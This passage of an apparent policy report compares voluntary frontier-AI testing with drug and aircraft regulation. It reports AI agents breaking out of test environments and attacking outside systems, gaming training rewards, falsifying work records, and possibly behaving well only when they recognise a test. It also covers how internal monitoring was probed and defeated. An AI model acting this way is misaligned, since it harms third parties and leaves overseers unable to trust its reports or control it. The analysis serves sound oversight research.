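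If each run used one model, Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The runs were not independent, because some agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left for them. The rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would act outside its task elsewhere.

AISI stressed that the public could not get the models in the form it had tested. Anthropic's selected partners got a version closer to the tested one. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Mythos 5 also runs without cyber safeguards for them. At the end of August, more than two months after first giving these partners the model, Anthropic was still writing the safety practices it would ask them to follow.

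### Models in use before a review begins

The review under Executive Order 14409 can start up to 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners. For Mythos Preview, the earliest start would have been early March. Anthropic was already training the model in February, when it noticed that the model was learning to game its rewards and went back to a copy from three days earlier. The research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion would not have been reviewed, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

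Developers also use their models internally. Anthropic found by April that its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its usual methods of controlling access and monitoring activity. Before the July accident, OpenAI monitored most but not all internal use of coding agents. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before public release did not adequately manage the risks of AI, because models could be dangerous before they were released.

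An Anthropic experiment suggests that some of the causes arise during training. Researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat on. They then put it into simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI accidents. The model tried to break out and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than Anthropic's ordinary models did. During an overhaul in the spring, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its main training mix as faulty. An examiner who receives only a finished model can test for the resulting behaviour, but by then it is too late to remove the faulty tasks from the model's training.

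A review shortly before release can still protect the public, because release gives many more people access to the model, including some who will try to misuse it. But the review comes too late to prevent accidents during the developer's own tests.

### Pauses, containment and outside checks

OpenAI and Anthropic replied that they had slowed down and strengthened their controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the Hugging Face intrusion and Astra's cyber skills as the two main reasons for the company's caution. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest training run until 28 August. It isolated its test systems more strictly, and it now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with access to tools that is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to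 pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI also pointed to Astra's behaviour in a simulation that OpenAI built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the test around an accident it already understood, and Astra still carried out unrequested attacks in AISI's simulation, which was different.

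Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training tasks. Before resuming the tests, it built software to block attempts to leave a test environment. It also asked outside testers to check the isolation before each evaluation, make sure every exercise could be solved, and monitor the runs live. In July, Anthropic described its accidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By the end of August, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and recklessness, which better isolation can contain but does not remove.

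Outside reviewers could confirm more about the accidents than about OpenAI's fixes. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' work. They did not assess OpenAI's planned changes, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records, though only on a small scale. The falsification matters because OpenAI's new controls rely heavily on monitoring what agents think and do.

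In March a METR employee found several vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems. In October METR and Redwood staff spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Such tests are meant to find weaknesses that the companies can then repair, but the October result is evidence against treating the new monitoring as a complete solution.

METR's access to Anthropic was also limited at first. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. On 15 October the company announced better terms for future work, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Six METR employees received access broadly comparable to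 that of Anthropic's risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. They should also be able to look for accidents that the company's searches have missed.

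## Which arrangements could work in voluntary AI testing

Anthropic gave METR employees access close to that of its own risk assessors, though no law required it, so voluntary agreements can evidently give outside testers extensive access. These agreements are weakest when a developer dislikes a test's findings, because it can give the next tester less access or invite no one. A drug company in the same position would still need the FDA's approval.

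Some drug and aviation arrangements worked because both sides gained from them, and a developer and a government institute can copy those in a contract or memorandum. Others worked because companies had to comply. A voluntary version of these may seem to work the same way until the first serious disagreement, when the developer could refuse to go along.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What made it work for drugs or aircraft | Did it rest on legal power? | Could it transfer to voluntary AI testing? |
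|---|---|---|---|
| Protected sharing of secrets | Companies had to submit data, and the FDA removes trade secrets before publishing | Partly | By agreement |
| Test plans and criteria agreed beforehand | The agency that agreed the plan also made the final decision | Partly | By agreement |
| Stepwise exposure with stopping rules | The FDA can halt a trial, and many sponsors choose to appoint monitoring committees | Partly | By agreement, if the developer publishes its rules first |
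| Fixed review period | Laws, regulations and fee agreements set the timetable | Mostly | By agreement |
| Default rule | The authority could block the product | Yes | Only with a law |
| Authority's own analysis of raw data | Companies could not sell a drug without handing over the data | Yes | Partly by agreement; complete records only with a law |
| Public advice and published reasons | The FDA had a decision to explain and a duty to publish its analysis | Yes | Test results by agreement; reasons for a decision only with a law |
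| Company fees | Applicants paid whatever the FDA decided | Yes | Only with a law |
| Delegation | The FAA kept the certificate and could take work back | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Control of later changes | Manufacturers needed permission for significant changes | Yes | Retesting by agreement; a ban on untested changes only with a law |
| Reporting after release | Companies had a legal duty to report, with deadlines | Yes | Only with a law |

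Congress could require developers to report accidents, pay for testing or hand over records, and still let them release any model without premarket clearance.

### Where developers gain from agreeing

Confidentiality is the easiest matter to settle, since developers want to protect their weights and testers want to protect their questions. Confidentiality terms can cover both, but testers still would not know whether the developer had handed over everything relevant. The FAA's trouble with MCAS came from what Boeing left out of its documents. A memorandum could follow the 2020 aircraft certification law by listing what the developer must disclose, such as any internal test in which the model acted outside its instructions. A developer that withheld a listed result would then find it hard to claim that the omission was an oversight.

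Both sides also gain from settling the tests in advance. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute criticizes the fact that AI companies choose the measures for their own red-teaming, whereas drug companies agree on theirs with FDA staff. U.S. law provides a strong form of such an agreement for "breakthrough" medical devices, which promise better treatment or diagnosis of very serious conditions. The FDA can agree in writing to a clinical protocol that binds both the agency and the company. The two can change the protocol by mutual agreement. To change it without the company's consent, the director of the reviewing office must first offer the company a meeting and then find in writing that a substantial scientific issue has arisen.

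CAISI and a developer could sign a very similar agreement. They would specify the model version, the number of runs and the behaviour that counts as a failure, and the developer would say what it would do after each result. They would need the escape clause more often than the FDA does, because a new jailbreak can make a test obsolete within weeks.

The developer would still get less from such an agreement than a drug company does. A drug company that runs the agreed trial and gets good results can expect approval, while a developer that passes is only allowed to do what it could have done anyway. After the suspension of Fable 5, the most valuable reward would be a promise that the government will not restrict a model over a risk it has already tested and accepted, unless new evidence appears. The administration could adopt that policy without Congress, but a later official could drop it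 just as easily, so developers would be right not to rely on it fully.

Stepwise exposure could work without a legal power like the FDA's to halt a trial. Drug companies already accept stopping rules that the law does not require, through data monitoring committees. They appoint these committees because a trial that harms its patients can ruin the drug and the company. AI developers have a similar interest in avoiding harm, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published stopping rules for its staged releases.

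A developer could write such rules with little effort. It might give 50 organisations access to a model for 30 days, log every run, share the logs with an outside committee, and promise not to add more organisations if the model attacks anything outside its task more often than an agreed rate. The developer has to publish the rule before the first stage, because the commercial pressure to expand will be strongest once customers are waiting. This works only while the developer runs the model on its own servers and can cut off access, which it can no longer do once it publishes the weights.

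### Where agreements fall short

Executive Order 14409 needs no default rule because it does not let the government block a release. The government could still refuse to buy models it has not tested. The AI Now Institute cites the federal certification programme for cloud services that hold government data as a precedent. Such a purchasing rule would influence only developers that want federal contracts.

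If Congress did create a veto, the best default would depend on whether anyone could undo a release. The default for drug trials, which lets a trial proceed unless the regulator objects, could suit a model that customers reach through the developer's servers, if the authority could order the developer to switch it off. For a model that anyone can download, the 1962 rule, which bars release until the regulator approves, is safer. That rule would heavily burden open-source developers, so it would be reasonable only above a high threshold of dangerous ability.

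An AI testing institute that has access to a model can produce new data whenever it likes, an advantage over the FDA, which cannot repeat a drug trial. But the institute depends on the developer for the model's history, including records of training and accidents. Outside reviewers could examine the Hugging Face intrusion only because OpenAI gave them access. Nobody outside a company can tell whether the records it chooses to share are complete, and the company itself may not know, since Anthropic took months to find its fourth break-in.

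Whether a testing body publishes its reasons depends on the government at least as much as on developers. The AI Now Institute traces the FDA's openness partly to a 2007 law that required the agency to share the analysis behind its approvals and companies to publish some of their data. AISI publishes results without such a law. CAISI stopped publishing because White House officials told it to, and a more generous agreement with OpenAI or Google would not have changed that. A statutory duty to publish would make such an order much harder to give.

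Fees are a poor fit for a voluntary system. If five developers split the testing budget equally, any one of them could remove a fifth of it by leaving after an unwelcome result. The AI Now Institute notes that even the FDA's compulsory fees give companies some influence, because the agency has to account for its budget to them regularly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) still recommends mandatory fees, because a regulator without money depends on the industry in other ways. For scale, it cites Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, with revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and its nuclear regulator, with about £90 million and 700 staff. CAISI, by comparison, has about $10 million.

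Delegation hardly transfers, because CAISI issues no certificates and so has no findings to delegate. The private assessors inside OpenAI work under agreements with OpenAI. But the protection that Congress gave Boeing's delegates after the 737 MAX crashes could transfer. An agreement could let an assessor report a serious finding directly to CAISI or AISI without the developer's permission, and forbid the developer from ending the assessor's work in retaliation. A developer has some reason to sign such an agreement if it wants outsiders to believe its assessors.

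Reporting after release needs to be required by law, because a company that reports its accidents looks worse than a competitor that keeps quiet. Victims cannot be relied on to report accidents instead, because they may not notice them. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into did not know until Anthropic told them. The FDA can supplement doctors' reports with health records, but the closest equivalent in AI is the record of what users and agents did, which the developer usually holds.

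California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a law of this lighter kind. It lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and it gives government bodies a role in checking the developers' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes California's law as a way to gather evidence before governments commit to stricter rules. The report also says that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

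### Change control plans for AI medical devices

Makers of medical devices that use AI also want to update them often. A program that reads scans may improve each time its maker retrains it, but a significant change normally requires a new application to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

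In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff said a plan should describe each change the manufacturer intends to make and, for each one, how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result against pass marks fixed beforehand, and release the update. The plan should also assess the benefits and risks of every change, alone and in combination. A plan is optional, and if the FDA and the company cannot agree on one, the agency may still authorise the device without it.

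The staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to work faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of real cancers it highlights) and specificity (the share of healthy areas it leaves unmarked) stay above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the software, finds that it processes images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, and releases it. It records the change but does not apply to the FDA. If it then wants doctors to use a different dose of the imaging drug, it must apply, because the plan did not cover the dose.

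Changes made under an FDA predetermined change control plan must keep the device within its intended use. FDA staff advised companies to propose only a few specific changes that they can test, and automatic updates need clear boundaries. The August 2025 version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* has the same three parts. Most changes to the plan itself need a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

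The rules also prevent a series of small updates from changing the baseline for comparison, which the FAA found had happened with some aircraft before 2000. The manufacturer has to compare each modified version with the original device, not just with the previous update. Many devices reach the market because they resemble one that the FDA has already cleared, and under the U.S. Code a company may use only the cleared version for that comparison, not one changed later under a plan.

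A developer and CAISI could write a similar plan for a frontier model. The plan might allow the developer to retrain the model to follow instructions more closely, as long as the model's rate of unrequested attacks in a fixed set of tests stayed below an agreed ceiling. Adding tools, weakening safeguards or opening the model to a new class of users would require a new government test. CAISI would not have to examine every update, and the developer would know in advance which updates might cause a delay.

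Change control plans are harder to apply to a frontier model because it has no single intended use. Tests of an imaging system cover most of what it does, but retraining a general-purpose model could improve a dangerous skill that the plan did not cover. The institute would therefore need to keep some tests secret and run them itself from time to time. Even in medicine, change control plans are not enough on their own. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* argues that large language models need special methods of evaluation, and that hospitals should keep checking how AI performs locally after release.

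A device maker has a strong incentive to follow its change control plan, because doing so spares it the legal duty to apply again. An AI developer has no such duty, so these plans would work better under a law like the proposed American AI Security Act, which would require a new review after a substantial modification.

### Whether a frontier model is enough like a drug

Any such law has to address the objections of Carpenter and Ezell, who doubt that the conditions for approval regulation yet exist in frontier AI, though they do not call it impossible. Events since 2024 have strengthened some of their reasons and weakened others.

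One difficulty is defining the product. A drug is the same molecule for everybody, so researchers can pool evidence from thousands of patients. Pooling is harder once customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and regulators have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Aviation regulators face the same question with every modified airliner and have workable, if imperfect, rules. Executive Order 14409 avoids part of the problem by covering any model that passes a test of skill, however the developer built it. The difficulty is greatest for downloadable models, which thousands of people may alter without any one company being responsible for all the versions.

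Carpenter and Ezell also point out that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf, whereas somebody could steal and use an unreleased model. They suggest that approval might have to begin during development. OpenAI's research model broke into Hugging Face without anybody stealing it, which supports this suggestion.

Carpenter and Ezell's deeper concern is that regulators may be unable even to list the harms AI could cause, whereas with some other dangers only the probabilities are unknown. Part of that list now exists, since AISI can measure how often a model attacks targets outside its task and developers have records of real break-ins. But nobody can use a percentage from a simulation to estimate the expected damage, the way toxicologists can for liver injury. Tests of single agents would also have revealed little about what 1,200 of them could do with a shared message board. The objection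 has therefore weakened for cyber attacks by known methods, but much less for dangers that nobody has yet seen.

Carpenter and Ezell warn against banning anything that might conceivably end in catastrophe, since a tester can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any powerful technology. They want regulators to also consider how people would respond to the danger.

AI models, like aircraft and some drugs, can harm people who never used them. An aircraft can crash onto a town, and the FDA already regulates biological products that could spread infection. Enforcing rules across borders is a harder problem. The FDA can keep an unapproved foreign drug out of American pharmacies, but an attacker abroad can use a foreign model against American computers whether or not a US agency has cleared it.

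Carpenter and Ezell offer two partial replies. First, training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice and report a secret project. Second, strict rules sometimes spread. European drug regulation, once looser than American regulation, later moved towards it, although critics of regulation often predict the opposite. Neither reply helps much once people can download a capable model.

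Carpenter and Ezell mainly argue that governments can learn from weaker rules before adopting stronger ones. In 1906 Congress gave the government power to inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but the government gained a veto over most new drugs only in 1938, as pharmacology and testing methods improved. Voluntary AI testing could similarly prepare governments for stronger rules, but only if lawmakers see the results, and CAISI has published almost none since June 2026. Carpenter and Ezell admit that this approach has a serious weakness, because the worst accidents could happen before anyone has learned enough to prevent them.

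### Where to put the gate

Advocates of borrowing from the FDA disagree about what an authority should clear. The AI Now Institute, which takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, thinks FDA-style review fits particular applications best. A regulator can check whether a hiring program or a medical chatbot does what its maker claims, but it cannot examine every possible use of a general-purpose model. For the underlying models, the institute would at least require documentation, and it suggests drawing on financial regulation, which deals with shocks that spread through a system.

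The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It wants models to require approval, because a fault in a model can pass into every product that other companies build on it. High-risk applications would need a second approval. Outside auditors would take part in the approval process, and developers would have to tell regulators in advance about large training runs and planned modifications.

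The AI Now Institute is right that no examiner could declare a general-purpose model safe for everything, but its objection is weaker when approval covers only a few abilities that could cause severe harm. An examiner can test whether a model can take over a company's network without knowing how customers will use it. The most defensible law would therefore require approval before release only for those abilities, and leave the model's use in medicine or banking to the agencies that already regulate those fields.

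Government review could begin earlier, as it does in aviation, where the FAA and the manufacturer agree on the requirements while engineers are still designing the aircraft. An AI authority could authorise a large training run, agree on the tests while training was under way, and attach conditions to the final clearance. This would address some of the accidents that a review just before release comes too late to prevent. But officials would have to choose which training runs to cover. A threshold based on computing power is fairly easy to check, but it will miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to build them with less computing power.

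The AI Now Institute also wants regulators to examine whether AI products work. The FDA accepts some dangerous side effects when trials have shown that a drug helps. AI testers mostly measure danger, so they can report that a new model is riskier than the last one but not whether its benefits justify the risk. Opponents of clearance lack the same evidence about benefits when they argue that the losses from delay would be too great.

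### The cost of delay

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter essay prompted by Hassett's remark, argues that pre-approval would do even more harm in AI than in medicine. Its main example is propranolol, a beta blocker that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites expert estimates that attribute thousands of deaths a year to delays to such drugs. A late general-purpose model could slow work in hospitals, laboratories and cyber security at once, whereas a late drug harms people with one disease. Officials would still be too cautious, because the public blames them for visible accidents but rarely for missed benefits.

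The argument about officials' incentives is sound, and Peltzman's work on the 1962 drug law gives it some empirical support. The essay's comparison of timescales is much weaker. It compares the 10 to 15 years a drug takes from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months an AI model often stays current. But research and trials take up most of those years, and the FDA aims to decide on most complete applications within ten months. The AI reviews Washington has discussed would take 30 days, or 60 with an extension under the American AI Security Act. Thirty days is about 7 to 10% of the time such a model stays current, and the loss is smaller if the developer is still preparing the launch for part of the review.

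People also lose less while waiting for a new AI model than for a new drug. A patient may have no treatment until the FDA approves the first one, but users of a delayed AI model can keep using the previous model. With a month's delay, they go without the new model's improvements for that month, which could still matter a great deal to somebody defending a hospital network. The essay supports early access for defenders as well as voluntary testing.

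It also objects that large companies can absorb the cost of an approval system more easily than start-ups and university laboratories can, and this is harder to answer. The Ada Lovelace Institute shares the worry and suggests lighter requirements and practical help for small developers with few users. A high capability threshold would exempt most of them, though not a small group that releases a very capable open model.

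The essay also argues that requiring companies to get permission before releasing a tool that produces speech could violate the First Amendment. American courts would have to settle that. The AI Now Institute considers the question open and thinks a rule about selling a product might be legally safer than one about marketing it. A permission requirement that covered only the ability to carry out cyber attacks would probably be easier to defend than a general licence, because officials would have no reason to judge what a model says.

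Delay does the most damage when nobody knows how long it will last or how to end it. Londoño, who also opposes an FDA for AI, wants Congress to set clear limits that apply only to significant risks and to put regulators under oversight. He would not call that premarket clearance, but in practice it is close to a narrow approval requirement with published criteria and a deadline.

### What thirty days of testing can show

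Suppose a developer gives an institute a model for 30 days, and they agree to test for one dangerous behaviour, an attack on a computer outside the assigned task. The institute wants to be 95% confident that this happens in fewer than 1% of runs. By the 3/*n* rule, it needs 300 runs without an attack, or 3,000 to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

With exercises that take a few minutes, either number is manageable. Agents now work for much longer, however. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 worth of tokens to take over AISI's Zero Energy network. Assume that each run takes as long and costs as much, and that the institute spends 10 of its 30 days on the runs and the rest on preparing them and studying the results. One copy of the test network could then complete 15 runs. If a member of staff needs an hour to read the record of each run, which is optimistic, the institute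 would need:

| Rate to rule out | Runs without an attack | Copies of the test network | Cost of tokens | Reading time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% or more | 300 | 20 | $50,400 | 300 hours |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 200 | $504,000 | 3,000 hours |

CAISI could probably afford the smaller test. The larger one would use about 5% of the institute's annual budget on tokens alone and occupy about 19 people for a month to test one behaviour of one model. The institute could have another AI model screen the records first. But if that model detected only 80% of attacks, 300 runs with no detected attacks would rule out only rates above 1.25%, and the institute would need 375 such runs to rule out rates above 1%.

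The two sides also have to decide in advance what happens if the model attacks once. A model with a true attack rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, has a 78% chance of at least one attack in 300 runs. If the institute plans from the start to tolerate one attack, it needs about 475 runs for the 1% limit and 4,750 for 0.1%. It should not start with 300 runs and add 175 only if it sees an attack, because a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Repeated looks at drug trial data produce false successes for the same reason.

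Even 3,000 clean runs would probably miss break-ins as rare as those in Anthropic's own tests. The calculations also assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Carpenter and Ezell cite research suggesting that training may encourage advanced models to behave well when someone tests them, and AISI thought GPT-6 Astra might have detected its simulation. Suppose that a model recognises a share *s* of the tests and never attacks in those. If it attacks at rate *p* when it does not recognise a test, the institute will see attacks at the lower rate (1 − *s*)*p*. After *n* clean runs, the upper bound on *p* is therefore

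*p* ≈ 3 / [*n*(1 − *s*)]

If the model recognises 90% of tests, 300 clean runs rule out only failure rates above 10%, and 3,000 rule out rates above 1%. The institute would need 30,000 clean runs to rule out rates above 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs can put an upper limit on the failure rate in real use.

The institute cannot simply correct for this, because it does not know *s*. It can search the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Models may also recognise tests most often in the scenarios that matter most, because a tester has to build an unusually tempting situation to see whether a model will attack.

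Tests may also overstate how often a model attacks in ordinary use if it takes more risks when it believes nothing is real, as Mythos 5 may have done. They would still indicate what the model might do if it mistook a real system for a simulated one.

Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognize by building them from records of real work, if the developer and its customers agree to share those records. Carpenter and Ezell also suggest examining a model's internal calculations, though in 2024 they considered it an open question whether such methods could reveal much about large models.

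The early stages of a release provide evidence from real use rather than simulation. If 50 partners each gave the model 200 tasks a day, there would be 300,000 runs after 30 days. If monitoring found no attacks, the 3/*n* rule would exclude attack rates above about one in 100,000 for similar work, provided that monitoring would have caught every attack and the runs were independent. But these runs involve real systems, so an attack may harm somebody before monitoring detects it.
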